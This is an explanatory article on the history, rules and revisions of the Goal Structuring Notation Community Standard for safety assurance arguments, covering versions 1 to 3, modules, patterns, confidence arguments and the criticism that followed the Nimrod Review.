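# The GSN Community Standard and the Assurance Case Working Group that maintains it

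## The notation and its first standard, from the early 1990s to 2011

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing an argument. Engineers mostly use it to set out why they believe a system is safe enough to operate. Each claim, item of evidence and piece of background has its own labelled shape, and arrows show how they relate. Researchers at the University of York devised the notation in the early 1990s. In November 2011, a group of users from industry and academia issued version 1 of the GSN Community Standard, which defines the symbols and advises on their use. The Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a UK professional association for system safety, issued version 2 in 2018 and version 3 in 2021.

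These arguments belong to assurance cases. The *GSN Community Standard Version 1* (2011) defines an assurance case as a reasoned and compelling argument, backed by evidence, that a system, service or organisation will do what its makers intend, for a stated use in a stated environment. A safety case is an assurance case about safety. The standard carries the name of Origin Consulting, the York firm that held the copyright for the contributors.

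### Why engineers drew the argument

British safety cases grew out of dissatisfaction with prescriptive rules. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, begins their history with a government committee under Lord Robens, which argued in 1972 that whoever creates a risk should control it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods open. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people, and Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended goal-based safety cases for the offshore industry. Within a decade of their adoption, reportable offshore accidents in the UK had fallen by more than 75%, though Rushby gives no comparison to show how much of the fall was due to safety cases. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, described a similar shift across Europe, from complying with prescriptive codes to arguing that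 a system is acceptably safe.

The requirement for an explicit argument came from nuclear engineers. In the late 1970s the UK was considering an American reactor design whose shutdown system relied on computers. The engineers' safety cases were narratives about the design, and they had no good way to fit computers into them. So they asked for an argument explaining how the evidence met the goals.

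For years people wrote safety arguments in ordinary prose, and reviewers struggled with them. *Safety Case Development*, a York paper by Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, described safety cases that were growing in size, complexity and cost as systems became more integrated and certification more demanding. Rushby quotes a 1995 account by the same three researchers, who always had to annotate and cross-reference the text of a safety case to find its argument. The argument was often convincing, they wrote, but "the onus on discovering the argument was on the reader".

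Origin Consulting traces GSN to a York project called ASAM-II and names two influences. One was the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose *The Uses of Argument* (1958) analysed everyday arguments into a claim, the grounds for it, and a "warrant" that justifies the step from the grounds to the claim. The other was a family of methods, of which KAOS was an early example, for working out what a system must do by breaking large goals into smaller ones. These methods probably explain why GSN calls a claim a "goal". Rushby regrets Toulmin's influence, because Toulmin's scheme gives up the separation between reasoning and subject matter that makes a logical proof checkable. Toulmin was concerned with fields such as ethics and aesthetics, where people may not agree even on the premises. Rushby would have assurance cases keep classical logic and adjust it only to cope with uncertainty.

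Tim Kelly developed the notation in his doctoral thesis at York, *Arguing Safety*. Version 1 of the standard dates the thesis to 1998. The declarations in versions 2 and 3 misprint the year as 1988, and *The Goal Structuring Notation*, York's case study for the UK's national research assessment (REF), gives 1999. The standard's method for building an argument from the top down comes from the thesis. The writer of an argument states the main claim, records the background a reader needs to understand it, chooses a line of argument, records the basis for that choice, and writes the smaller claims that the line of argument requires. The writer then repeats these steps for each smaller claim until evidence can support it directly.

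Version 1 illustrates the method with a fictional factory press. The claim that the press is acceptably safe splits into two arguments, one about its hazards and one about compliance with regulations. One hazard is that the drive machinery catches an operator's hands. A claim that a cage surrounds the motor, clutch and belts appears below this hazard, followed by a claim that the design gives adequate protection and finally an inspection report.

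### How users agreed on version 1

The standard came out of a consensus process from 2007 to 2011. According to the document history printed by Origin Consulting, a standardisation committee received draft 0.3 on 2 May 2010, and draft 1.0 went to the wider user community for comment on 19 May. The committee reviewed draft 1.1 in September 2011. The history dates the finished document to 16 November "2911", a misprint for 2011, which is the year in the SCSC's catalogue entry for GSN User Community WG's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard (Version 1)*.

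Twenty-five people and sixteen organisations appear as contributors. York is the only university among them. The Ministry of Defence, BAE Systems, Thales, General Dynamics UK and Selex-Galileo represent defence, and most of the others are engineering or safety consultancies, including Adelard, which had developed a competing notation called Claims-Argument-Evidence.

According to the foreword, the standard was meant to provide an authoritative definition of the notation and guidance on good practice. Other parts of the document give a fair idea of the disagreements that made a standard necessary, which the foreword does not describe. An annex lists six non-standard symbols that readers might still meet because at least one commercial editing tool supported them. They stood for an undecided choice of strategy, a criterion, a constraint, a stakeholder, a model and a "problem", meaning a doubt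 about a goal. Only colour or shading distinguished a problem from a goal, so a reader of a black-and-white printout could have mistaken an objection for a claim. The contributors discouraged these symbols, arguing that a suitably worded context element could replace nearly all of them.

The guidance on common mistakes suggests that people used even the agreed symbols differently. Some authors recorded evidence as context. Others put claims inside strategies, where nothing could support them, or wrote what the contributors call an "essay in the box".

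### Elements, links and grammar

The agreed core of the notation has six elements. Each is a short statement inside a symbol, and the rules cover both the statement's grammar and the symbol's shape.

| Element | Symbol | Content | Form of the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | A single proposition: noun phrase plus verb phrase |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How the supporting goals establish the goal above | A brief description, such as "Argument by…" |
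| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | A noun phrase |
| Context | Rectangle with rounded ends | A reference to background information, or a statement of it | A noun phrase for a reference, a full sentence for a statement |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported | A full sentence |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason for a claim's inclusion or wording, or for a strategy | A full sentence |

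Two kinds of arrow connect these elements. SupportedBy has a solid head and may run from a goal to another goal, a strategy or a solution, but from a strategy only to a goal. InContextOf has a hollow head and runs from a goal or strategy to a context, assumption or justification. Both arrows start at the element that needs the support or background. Rushby observes that the two arrowheads are redundant, since the shape of the element at the far end already identifies the relationship. A hollow diamond under a goal or strategy marks an argument still to be developed. Annexes add symbols for reusable patterns and for modules.

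The grammar is meant to limit each goal to one claim, because a goal that contains two may have support for only one of them, and a reader may not notice. For example, the guidance tells authors to use separate goals to claim that a design copes with common-cause faults and that it copes with common-mode faults. It should be possible to delete every strategy without changing the logic, because the goals make the argument and strategies only explain it.

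### The control-system example

All three versions of the standard introduce the notation with the same small diagram about an unnamed control system. The goal structure (the GSN term for a connected diagram like this) is as follows, without its background elements.

```
G1  The control system is acceptably safe
    G2  Identified hazards are gone or sufficiently reduced
        S1  Argue hazard by hazard
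            G4  H1: eliminated               -> Sn1 formal verification
            G5  H2: under 1 in a million     -> Sn2 fault tree analysis
                    per year
            G6  H3: under 1 in a thousand    -> Sn2 fault tree analysis
                    per year
    G3  Software meets the integrity level its hazards require
        S2  Argue over primary and secondary protection
            G7  Primary system: SIL 4        -> Sn3 process evidence
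            G8  Secondary system: SIL 2      -> Sn4 process evidence
```

The left-hand branch of the drawing, under G2, deals with hazards. Contexts refer to the list of hazards, which came from a functional hazard analysis, and to the targets for tolerable risk. Under those targets, H3 can be acceptable at a probability a thousand times higher than H2. Assumption A1 is that all hazards have been identified. The evidence for the two probabilities is fault tree analysis, which works out how combinations of component failures could cause a given hazard.

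The other branch concerns software. Safety integrity levels (SILs) run from 1 to 4, and higher levels require more rigorous development. The primary protection system has SIL 4 and the secondary one SIL 2, and records of the development process support each claim. The argument also includes a justification, J1, that the apportionment of levels is correct and complete.

Origin Consulting uses this branch to show why a diagram is useful. A reader could reasonably ask whether anyone has demonstrated that levels 4 and 2 suit the hazards, and the developers might then have to justify the allocation. Sn3 and Sn4 may show that the teams followed the procedures for their levels, but they are not evidence that the levels were right. J1 is only an assertion that they were. This gap might have been harder to find in a prose report, but in the diagram a reader can find it by looking for what lies beneath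 J1.

The example also doesn't follow some of the advice later in the same document. The guidance recommends that the goal just above a solution describe what the evidence shows, and that a solution cite the relevant section of a report. In the example, the goal "Hazard H1 has been eliminated" is supported directly by a solution labelled "Formal Verification".

### What a link asserts

An arrow from G1 to G2 and another to G3 mean that if G2 and G3 are both true, that is enough to establish G1. In logical notation the author asserts

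(G2 ∧ G3) → G1

and makes a similar assertion at every other step. An assumption joins the premises, so the hazard step reads (A1 ∧ G4 ∧ G5 ∧ G6) → G2. A solution under a goal asserts that the evidence suffices for that goal. The top claim is established only if every one of these steps holds and the evidence at the bottom is sound.

Origin Consulting states that GSN records an asserted argument and that using the notation does not establish the argument's truth. Ten years later, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group made the point more strongly in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), which leaves the reader to decide whether the top goal has adequate support and recommends that authors and approvers examine the structure critically to remove bias.

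The definition of a link refers to sufficiency, as a deductive proof would, which is in some tension with version 1's guidance on review. That guidance describes assurance arguments as generally inductive, meaning that their premises make the conclusion probable without guaranteeing it. A reviewer therefore has to judge how strong each step is. The guidance provides questions to ask, such as whether the evidence covers every hazard and whether two supposedly separate analyses rest on the same flawed model, but no scale for rating the answers. Rushby reports that there is no generally accepted method for measuring the strength of an inductive argument.

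Rushby also objects to steps that authors leave unexplained. In the example, G1 leads straight to G2 and G3 with no strategy between them, which the standard allows. Presumably, dealing with the hazards and building the software to the right level are together enough for safety, but the diagram doesn't show why, and two readers may supply different reasons. Version 3 still treats strategies as optional, though sometimes useful.

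### How the core rules changed by 2021

The six elements, the two links and the permitted connections all remained in version 3, but four of the rules around them had changed by then. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 2* (2018) made one of the changes and part of another, and version 3 made the rest in 2021.

| Rule | Version 1 (2011) | Version 2 (2018) | Version 3 (2021) |
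|---|---|---|---|
| Element identifiers | Optional | Optional, unique within a module | Mandatory, unique within a module |
| Loops | No general ban in the core rules | No general ban in the core rules | Forbidden for both links |
| Several supports for one goal | All required | All required | All required, as one indivisible relationship |
| Reach of context | In the guidance: covers the sub-goals | In the core rules: covers the whole supporting argument | As in version 2 |

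An argument that relies on its own conclusion is a textbook fallacy, but Origin Consulting addressed this only in the annex on modules, which ruled out circular support between them, and in the advice to reviewers, which described circular arguments as "rarely considered acceptable". Version 3 closed the gap by defining a goal structure as a directed acyclic graph, a network of one-way arrows in which no path leads back to its starting point. One goal may still support several others, but no goal may support itself or provide its own context, even through a chain of intermediate elements.

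Under the 2021 wording, inferences are indivisible, so the two arrows leaving G1 make a single inference and neither asserts anything alone. The arrow from G1 to G2 is therefore not a separate claim that G2 lends G1 some support. The same holds when two strategies sit under one goal, an arrangement that Rushby had criticised as shorthand for a missing layer of goals. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group miscounted the SupportedBy links in this passage, giving three for a diagram with two strategies and four supporting goals, which needs six.

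The status of the text also changed, which may matter as much as any of the other changes. Part 1 of the standard is normative, meaning that it sets the rules, but in versions 1 and 2 the introduction calls Part 1's section on the meaning of the structures "more informative". Version 3 drops that qualification and makes the meaning normative along with the symbols.

Versions 1 and 2 of the standard define the scope of an assumption inconsistently, first as the entire argument and then, in the next sentence, as only the argument supporting the goal to which the assumption is attached. Version 3 removes the contradiction by using the phrase "the relevant argument", but doesn't specify which argument is relevant.

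### The dispute over context

Context has caused more trouble than any other element. In *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, Graydon (2014) used an example from the standard to ask what it means to attach C2, "Control System Definition", to the claim that the control system is acceptably safe. The argument's author might be asserting that the system in operation matches the definition, only identifying which system the argument is about, or pointing to a document where the reader can look up details.

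The choice of reading affects whether the argument is sound. If C2 asserts a match, someone has to check it, because a false premise undermines the conclusion. An identification cannot be true or false. The effect of a pointer is unclear, since a reader could look up anything in the document. Version 1's guidance forbids using context for information that supports a claim's validity, so Graydon ruled out the first reading but not the other two. C1, "Operating Role and Context", seems to favour the pointer reading, since the goal it is attached to mentions no operating role.

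Kelly's thesis did not settle the matter. Kelly wrote there that context clarifies the "basis" of a claim, and one of the thesis's examples attaches context to an item of evidence, which version 1 does not permit. In discussion with Graydon, Kelly suggested another possibility, that lower-level goals inherit the understanding that the context creates rather than the information itself.

Meanwhile Richard Hawkins and colleagues had proposed a form of safety argument that depends on its context. In their example of an insulin pump, a list of credible hazards serves as context for an argument that addresses each hazard in turn. If the list omits a hazard, the argument fails. Graydon concluded that attaching a document as context in this scheme makes two claims, that the document is the kind its label implies and that it is fit for the use the argument makes of it. Both claims are premises, which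 the standard's guidance excludes from context.

Graydon proposed restricting context to definitions. Each context element would give a phrase and its meaning, and readers would treat the argument as though the meaning replaced the phrase. Rushby accepted the proposal and went further, arguing that if context only explains words, a hyperlink could replace the symbol. He thought anything a claim depends on should be an assumption or a further premise. The control-system example already does this in part, since the hazard list is a context while A1 states separately that the list is complete. Rushby also complained that contexts clutter the page, making up more than a third of the example. They are 6 of its 22 elements, and the proportion passes a third only if A1 and J1 are included.

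The later wording answers part of the criticism. Since 2018 the core rules have stated that context applies to the whole argument beneath the element it is attached to, but they still don't settle what context asserts. In version 3 of the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's standard, the core rules say that context defines or constrains the scope of a claim, which suits a definition. They also call it "supplementary information", which suits a pointer, and keep the remark from 2011 that a contextual statement makes an assertion.

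Suppose the control system's definition mentions that an operator tests the alarm every day. One reader takes C2 as naming the system and reads the one-in-a-million figure for hazard H2 as unconditional. Another takes the whole definition into account and reads the figure as holding only while the daily tests continue. Both can find support in the 2021 text.

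## Patterns, modules and a new maintainer, 2011 to 2021

Revision of the standard began soon after version 1 came out in November 2011. A review group collected users' comments and agreed on a series of clarifications and minor corrections. It was also developing a fuller notation for modules, which are parts of an argument that different people can write and maintain separately. The review group's work stalled in 2014, but the history that the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group printed in version 2 gives no reason.

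In 2017 the review group merged into the SCSC's new Assurance Case Working Group (ACWG), which chose to publish the agreed corrections and hold back anything that wasn't yet mature. The ACWG published version 2 on 31 January 2018, with the same list of contributors as version 1. The introduction describes an appendix of proposed additions for users to try, but the contents page doesn't list one. It also lists no counterpart to version 1's page or so of guidance on modules. The ACWG didn't publish the module work until 4 May 2021, when it released version 3 with about eleven pages of guidance on modules.

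### The working group

The ACWG maintains GSN and writes general guidance on assurance cases. Under its terms of reference (SCSC, 2021), anyone in the world can join, whether or not they belong to the SCSC. Members meet for a day about every three months and do the detailed work in between. Those present decide by consensus if they can and by simple majority otherwise. A majority also chooses the leader, who has no fixed term. Disputes that the members can't settle may go to the SCSC's steering group.

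Members or their employers pay the expenses. This probably favours organisations that can spare someone for a day each quarter, since only attendees vote. The terms allow requests that an organisation reduce its representation to keep the balance fair across sectors and interest groups.

Williams (2021), who led the group, introduced version 3 in *Assurance Case WG* alongside a companion document, the *Assurance Case Guidance*, which covers common problems and good practice in assurance cases generally. Jane Fenn of BAE Systems now chairs the group, according to SCSC's *Assurance Cases Working Group (ACWG)*. Williams and Fenn had both contributed to version 1. A sub-group maintains GSN itself. Its members, according to SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation*, include engineers who use GSN on major projects, researchers, tool vendors and a liaison with the publisher of SACM, a data model for exchanging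 assurance cases between tools.

The licence changed along with the maintainer. Versions 2 and 3 have a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and adapt the text for any purpose if they credit the ACWG and indicate their changes.

Version 3 is still the latest, according to SCSC's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) Standard*. In two footnotes to the standard, the ACWG acknowledges that it inconsistently uses the terms for challenges to an argument. It promises to resolve this in "the next Version", but gives no date.

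### Patterns

Engineers often need to make nearly the same argument about several hazards or several systems. A pattern is a reusable argument with gaps for an author to fill. In the control-system example, a pattern could replace the separate goals for hazards H1, H2 and H3 with a single goal, "{Hazard H} has been sufficiently mitigated". A mark under the goal shows that the placeholder in curly brackets still needs replacing. The evidence can also have gaps. For example, a pattern might specify only "quantitative evidence", and the author would choose between fault tree analysis and Markov modelling, which calculates probabilities from the states a system can move between.

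Other symbols sit on the links and show how many branches the finished argument should have. The ACWG revised their definitions in version 3.

| Symbol | Version 2 (2018) | Version 3 (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Solid ball | Zero or more copies of the branch | One or more copies, unless a label such as "0..x" permits none |
| Hollow ball | Zero or one copy | The branch may be present or absent |
| Solid diamond | "Option": a selection such as 1 of 3 | "Choice": the same, but with no label the author may use any number from one to all |

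The solid ball's new default matters because many patterns argue over a list. Under the old default, an author could use a hazard-by-hazard pattern without including any hazards, leaving a strategy with nothing beneath it. Anyone who wants to permit an empty list must now say so.

The diamond's old name was confusing because the hollow ball already stood for something optional. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard* (2021), a set of slides on the changes, acknowledges that earlier versions mixed up choice and option. An author may leave out an optional branch, but a choice requires the author to pick from several branches. For example, the label "1 of 3" under G1 means that one of G2, G3 and G4 must support G1. The unlabelled diamond is permissive, so a pattern designer who needs two lines of argument has to write "2 of 3" beside it. A ball above the diamond repeats the whole choice,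 and a ball below it repeats only the branch it sits on.

In version 3, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group asks for a written definition with every pattern, because a diagram alone may not show whether the pattern suits the job. The definition should address twelve topics: name, intent, motivation, structure, participants, collaboration, applicability, consequences, implementation, examples, known uses and related patterns. The participants entry describes each element, and the collaboration entry explains how the elements work together. Applicability and consequences are probably the most important for safety. The applicability entry sets out the circumstances and assumptions that the pattern depends on, so that nobody applies it where they don't hold. The consequences entry lists the work left after someone uses the pattern, including any assumptions that still need support.

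### The fuel-control template

Normally an author must fill in every placeholder before delivering an argument. Version 3 makes an exception for templates, which suit arguments that repeat one structure many times. The author publishes the pattern with the data for filling it in, usually a table, and a symbol on the top element refers the reader to that data.

The example in SCSC's slides, which also appears in version 3, concerns aircraft software. The template's top claim is that <software Y> is acceptably safe to operate within <system Z>, and the claim below it is that the software's contribution to the system's hazards is acceptable. The template then has one goal for each <hazard X> and, beneath that, one for each <contribution W> that the software might make to the hazard. The table lists two hazards for the fuel control software in the engine system.

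| Hazard | Software functions that may contribute |
|---|---|
| Fuel starvation | Fuel distribution, fuel pump and fuel cut-off valve management |
| Fuel exhaustion | Fuel monitoring and fuel jettison management |

Filling in the template gives the following goals.

```
Fuel control software is acceptably safe in the engine system
    Its contribution to engine system hazards is acceptable
        Contribution to fuel starvation: acceptable
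            Fuel distribution management: acceptable
            Fuel pump management: acceptable
            Fuel cut-off valve management: acceptable
        Contribution to fuel exhaustion: acceptable
            Fuel monitoring management: acceptable
            Fuel jettison management: acceptable
```

The table has produced two hazard goals and five contribution goals, so the four goals in the template's main line of argument have become nine. To cover another system, the author adds rows to the table instead of drawing another diagram. The table also has rows for brake control software, with three hazards: runway excursion, runway overrun and fire from overheated brakes. The entries for the software's contributions to these hazards are still "TBD". The ACWG accepts such entries during development but not in a published argument, where the data must fill every placeholder and settle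 every option and choice. If a cell is blank, a reader may not know whether the author meant to leave it empty.

A template moves much of an argument's content into its table, where mistakes may be harder to see. If an engineer forgets a hazard, its goal never appears, but the diagram still looks complete. The fuel-control template addresses this risk only with an assumption that the list of system hazards is correct. It handles the software's contributions to each hazard more carefully, by citing a goal in a separate module, which states that the engineers have identified those contributions completely and correctly.

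The worked example has several mistakes. The ACWG points out one, that the table doesn't say whether to include an optional context about safety requirements. In the expanded diagram, one goal still has the placeholder letter in "Fuel Control software Y", and the identifier of the fuel pump goal includes part of the code for the cut-off valve. People make slips like these when they copy and edit by hand. In the slides, SCSC suggests that tools should ideally show the template with its table or generate the full diagram from them.

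### How modules fit together

Modules are useful when several organisations contribute to one assurance case. An aircraft manufacturer may need a safety argument from an engine supplier that wants to keep its design confidential. The supplier may want to reuse the argument for another customer, and both companies would like to change a component without rewriting everything. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group gives reuse, commercial boundaries and resilience to change as considerations when dividing an argument.

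A module's author first marks as public the elements that other modules may use. Another module can then cite a public goal with an away goal, which repeats the original wording exactly and names the module it comes from. The citing module can't develop the away goal further, because the goal's support belongs in the original module. There are also away solutions and away contexts. Version 3 added away assumptions and away justifications, mostly for use in contracts.

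Version 3 also made clear that using an away goal means asserting both that the borrowed goal supports the goal above it and that its original context is consistent with the context and assumptions that apply in the citing module. The ACWG also removed a conflict in the rules for links. Version 2's annex on modules had let a strategy lead directly to an away solution, although in the core notation a strategy can lead only to a goal.

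Next, the author publishes an interface, a list of what the module offers and what it needs. In version 3 the default interface contains

- the public goals, and any solutions and contexts that other modules may cite;
- the goals that still need support from elsewhere;
- all the context, assumptions and justifications that apply to those goals;
- the module's existing references to other modules.

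A module can have several interfaces for different readers. In one of the standard's examples, a module about a whole system has one interface for the hardware developer and another for the software developer. Each developer can see the safety requirements for its own part without seeing the module's full interface.

Suppliers can use an interface to hide their reasoning, but not the conditions their claims depend on. A supplier that publishes a goal must also publish any context the goal inherits from higher up in the argument. A customer who sees only the interface has to trust that the hidden argument is sound. This is a loss, because engineers adopted GSN partly so that reviewers could find the argument and question it. The ACWG's guidance lets a supplier share the full argument "for information only" and still restrict which elements others may cite, but that doesn't help a supplier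 whose reasoning is confidential.

A contract records how the goals in some modules support a goal in another. Away references create an implicit contract, though the guidance also recommends a table, to ensure that the authors have dealt with everything in the interfaces. If the available goals don't exactly match the goal that needs support, the guidance recommends a contract module, which presents the connection as an argument in GSN.

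Contracts also keep the modules independent of each other. An author can mark a goal "to be supported by contract" without knowing who will supply the support. If the manufacturer later changes its engine supplier, it may be able to write a new contract without changing the module that needed the support.

Two kinds of diagram show the result. The argument view shows the goals, strategies and evidence inside one module. The architecture view shows only modules and contracts, with a single line between two modules no matter how many of their elements connect. This was the "module view" in Version 2, but the ACWG renamed it because the word "module" already had too many uses. Arrows in the architecture view may run both ways, since two modules can support different goals in each other. The argument isn't necessarily circular in that case, but a reader has to open the modules to make sure no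 claim ends up supporting itself.

### A contract between three modules

In version 3's example of a contract, a goal in module A needs support, and modules B and C each offer a goal that provides part of it. The contract module brings the three goals together.

```
Goal requiring support                          (away goal, module A)
    Context: the contexts and assumption that apply to it in A
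    Strategy: argue over all the supporting goals, in context
        Justification: the goals in B and C together are enough
        Context goal: the contexts of B and C are consistent with A's

(away goal, module Confidence)
        Goal providing partial support          (away goal, module B)
            Context: the context that applies to it in B
        Goal providing partial support          (away goal, module C)
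            Context: the context that applies to it in C
```

The top goal is an away goal with support beneath it, which Version 3 allows only in contract modules. It is allowed here because module A has deliberately left that goal for the contract to support.

The ACWG sets out four checks for a contract: whether the offered goals match the goal that needs support, fully or in part; whether their contexts are compatible; whether each cited element exists in the interface of the module it comes from; and whether the supporting goals are enough.

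The check on context is necessary because modules B and C might both be sound and still fail to support A. Suppose A's goal requires a property to hold seven days a week, but the context of B's goal limits it to operations from Monday to Friday. The contract is then invalid because nothing supports the claim at weekends.

The same point in symbols may make the gap easier to see. Let G_A, G_B and G_C be the three goals, and let K_A, K_B and K_C be the conditions under which their authors claim them. The modules and the contract together assert

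K_B → G_B

K_C → G_C

(G_B ∧ G_C) → G_A

Module A needs K_A → G_A, and these three statements don't establish it. The missing step is

K_A → (K_B ∧ K_C)

B's and C's claims must hold under all the conditions that A's claim covers. On a Saturday, K_A is true and K_B is false, so B's argument does not support A's claim.

The diagram's goal about context is only that the contexts are "consistent". This condition is too weak for the example, because a context limited to weekdays doesn't contradict one that covers the whole week. A reviewer who looked only for contradictions might approve the contract.

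### The costs of dividing an argument

Contracts depend on each module's authors recording the right context. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group says working out what to record is "extremely difficult for complex systems". Checklists can help with familiar errors, such as one team supplying a measurement in units another team doesn't expect. They may miss subtler differences. For example, the tests behind a supplier's claim may have run on a processor with a different speed from the one in the finished product. The dispute over what a context element asserts also becomes more serious here, because whoever writes a contract may have to interpret contexts written at another company.

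Modules also create work in tracking versions. If every module's document cites the exact version of each module it depends on, a change to one document forces a new version of every document that cites it, and then of the documents that cite those. Where modules support each other, the changes can return to the module where they began. This could defeat one purpose of splitting up the argument, which was to limit the effects of a change. The ACWG suggests considering a single document that lists the current version of every module. Engineers can link this document to the matching version of the product.

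Nesting modules in an argument also restricts what its authors can cite. If an "applications" module sits inside a "software" module, an author working at the level of the whole system can cite a goal from the applications module only if the software module's interface includes it. The away goal then names the software module as its source. This protects the supplier's internal structure, but whoever maintains the software module must keep its interface up to date as the applications change.

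The guidance calls modular assurance cases "a powerful approach to addressing complexity" but offers no results from industrial projects to support this. Its contract diagram is generic, with labels such as "Goal Requiring support" instead of claims about a real product. The ACWG also expects suitable tools to enforce the validity of references between modules but doesn't report on any that do. Modules could plausibly make reuse easier and changes cheaper, but the standard contains no measurements of these benefits for an engineer to weigh against the extra work.

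## Confidence and counter-argument in version 3, 2021

A goal structure built from the top down starts with the conclusion that the system is acceptably safe. Critics object that this encourages authors to collect whatever supports that conclusion and overlook the rest. Version 3 introduced two sets of symbols that bear on the objection. Assurance claim points mark where a separate argument gives reasons for confidence, and the dialectic extension lets people record challenges in the diagram.

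### The Nimrod Review

The best-known version of the criticism followed a military accident. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, recalled in *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017) that fuel had leaked onto hot pipes in the lower fuselage, where the crew couldn't reach the fire and there was no automatic system to put it out.

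BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence, both later contributors to the GSN standard, had drawn up the Nimrod aircraft's safety case. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and wrote that it was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces the passage.

Haddon-Cave also criticised safety cases in general. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) quotes his complaint that they tend to "give the answer that the customer or designer wants". It also quotes his recommendation warning users of GSN and the competing notation, Claims-Argument-Evidence, not to assume the conclusion, and not to look for supporting evidence instead of analysing the risks properly. Neither passage compares diagrams with prose, where authors can make the same mistakes.

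In *Safety Case Depictions vs. Safety Cases* (2007), Habli and Kelly had already warned against mistaking a picture of the argument for the safety case itself. They wrote that a case's integrity depends mainly on the quality of its reasoning and the trustworthiness of its evidence. A tidy chart can therefore accompany a poor case. The warning carried some weight because Kelly had developed the notation.

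In *Safety Cases*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Rae (2014) suggested that engineers could suppose the system lacks the properties it needs, then ask which tests would reveal the problem. Rae argued that most evidence can't fully establish that a property holds, so engineers should choose evidence that would have had a good chance of showing that it didn't.

### Assurance claim points

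The idea behind assurance claim points is older than the standard. In December 2010, almost a year before version 1, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues proposed splitting a safety argument into two, one that makes direct claims about the system's safety and another that justifies confidence in the first. Their paper, *A New Approach to creating Clear Safety Arguments*, appeared in the proceedings of an SCSC symposium. Graydon, one of its four authors, later questioned the scheme's use of context.

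According to the ACWG's guidance, when a safety case uses a single argument, authors include anything that might affect safety, so the argument grows and its weaknesses become harder to see. The guidance requires everything in the "risk argument" to have a direct role in the chain of causes leading to a hazard, and its claims must be about the system. The hazard branch of the control-system example would mostly qualify, but much of the software branch would probably move to the confidence argument because it relies on records of the development process. The guidance adds a third part, the conformance argument, for compliance with standards and regulations.

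An assurance claim point connects the first two. It is a small black square with a label that directs the reader to the confidence argument, which may be a goal, a passage of text or a separate module. The square's position determines what that argument must address.

| Position of the square | Question for the confidence argument | Example from the control system |
|---|---|---|
| Link from a goal to its supporting goals or strategy | Are the supporting claims enough? | Does dealing with H1, H2 and H3 deal with the hazards? |
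| Link from a goal to a solution | Is the evidence good enough for this claim? | Can a fault tree support a figure of one in a million? |
| Link to a context | Does the context suit the argument? | Is this hazard list for the right system? |
| A solution or context itself | Is the document trustworthy? | Did competent people compile the hazard list? |

A context may need two squares because a document can be accurate but unsuitable. For example, a hazard list might contain no mistakes but describe an earlier model of the control system.

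Supporting goals together form one inference, so one square covers them all. Under G2, the square belongs on the link to strategy S1. A square below the strategy, on the link to the goal for H1, could refer to that goal alone or to the whole inference, and SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) advises against it. If there is no strategy, the square can sit across all the links.

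Claim points could be used to support J1, the unsupported assertion that the control system's integrity levels are correct. A square marking a claim point on the link between G3 and S2 could refer to an argument that levels 4 and 2 suit the hazards. In a similar example, SCSC drops the assumption that a hazard list is complete, because a confidence argument now supports it.

The rules for assumptions themselves are less clear. In the standard, the elements meant to have squares are those that refer to a document or other artefact, such as solutions and contexts. In the slides on version 3, SCSC also allows squares on assumptions and justifications. But a confidence argument for an assumption would support it and so turn it into an ordinary claim.

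### The insulin pump

The standard illustrates claim points with an example argument, made hazard by hazard, that a hypothetical insulin pump is adequately safe for routine use. The example has nine claim points, one on the inference from the hazards and two for each of the four contexts. The standard works out part of the argument for one of these contexts, the pump's design documentation.

```
Context: pump design documentation

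  Square on the link: does it suit the argument?
      Doubt: a patient may have altered the pump
          No reports of tampering; patients generally responsible
          The pump's own checks would probably reveal tampering

  Square on the context: is it trustworthy?
      Doubt: the word processor may have introduced errors
          No field reports of deficiencies in the word processor
          Testing and analysis of the pump would reveal an error
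      Doubt: it may be the wrong version
          (not developed in the example)
```

The ACWG calls these doubts "assurance deficits", meaning gaps in what people know about a step of the risk argument. The example gives two replies to each doubt it develops. One is that there is no evidence of the problem, and the other is that the problem would do little damage to the safety argument because something else would catch it.

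Some of the replies are stronger than others. A lack of reports is reassuring only if someone would have noticed the problem and reported it, and a patient who has altered a pump may prefer to keep quiet. The pump's built-in checks are better evidence because they don't rely on the patient. Testing could catch an error in the design document, but engineers who write their tests from the same document may repeat the error in the tests.

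In the longer version of the example, SCSC treats the possible use of the wrong document as a question of whether the context suits the argument, but in the standard it treats the wrong version as a question of trustworthiness. The working group published the two documents three months apart, so the distinction may be hard to apply consistently.

Confidence arguments could go on forever, since each is an argument that someone might doubt. The guidance therefore recommends claim points only for steps that are especially important, unusual or hard to justify. Engineers can respond to a doubt by changing the design, restricting how people use the system, strengthening the argument or gathering more evidence. They must then judge whether they can tolerate any doubt that remains.

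Neither document sets a numerical measure of confidence, though the guidance lists research that estimates probabilities. Such numbers would be difficult to combine because strong evidence in one part of an argument may make up for a weakness elsewhere, and two apparently separate lines of argument may depend on the same doubtful fact.

### Challenges and defeat

Dialectic means investigating the truth through reasoned argument, usually between people who disagree. The dialectic extension reuses the existing solution symbol for counter-evidence and the goal symbol for counter-claims. A dashed arrow called Challenges runs from either symbol to its target, which can be any element or link, including another Challenges arrow. A cross over the target marks it as defeated.

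A counter-claim is incomplete and only puts its target in doubt until it has its own argument and evidence. Version 3 suggests using these symbols in place of the old "problem" symbol, which was easy to mistake for a goal. A counter-claim also looks like a goal, but the dashed arrow distinguishes it.

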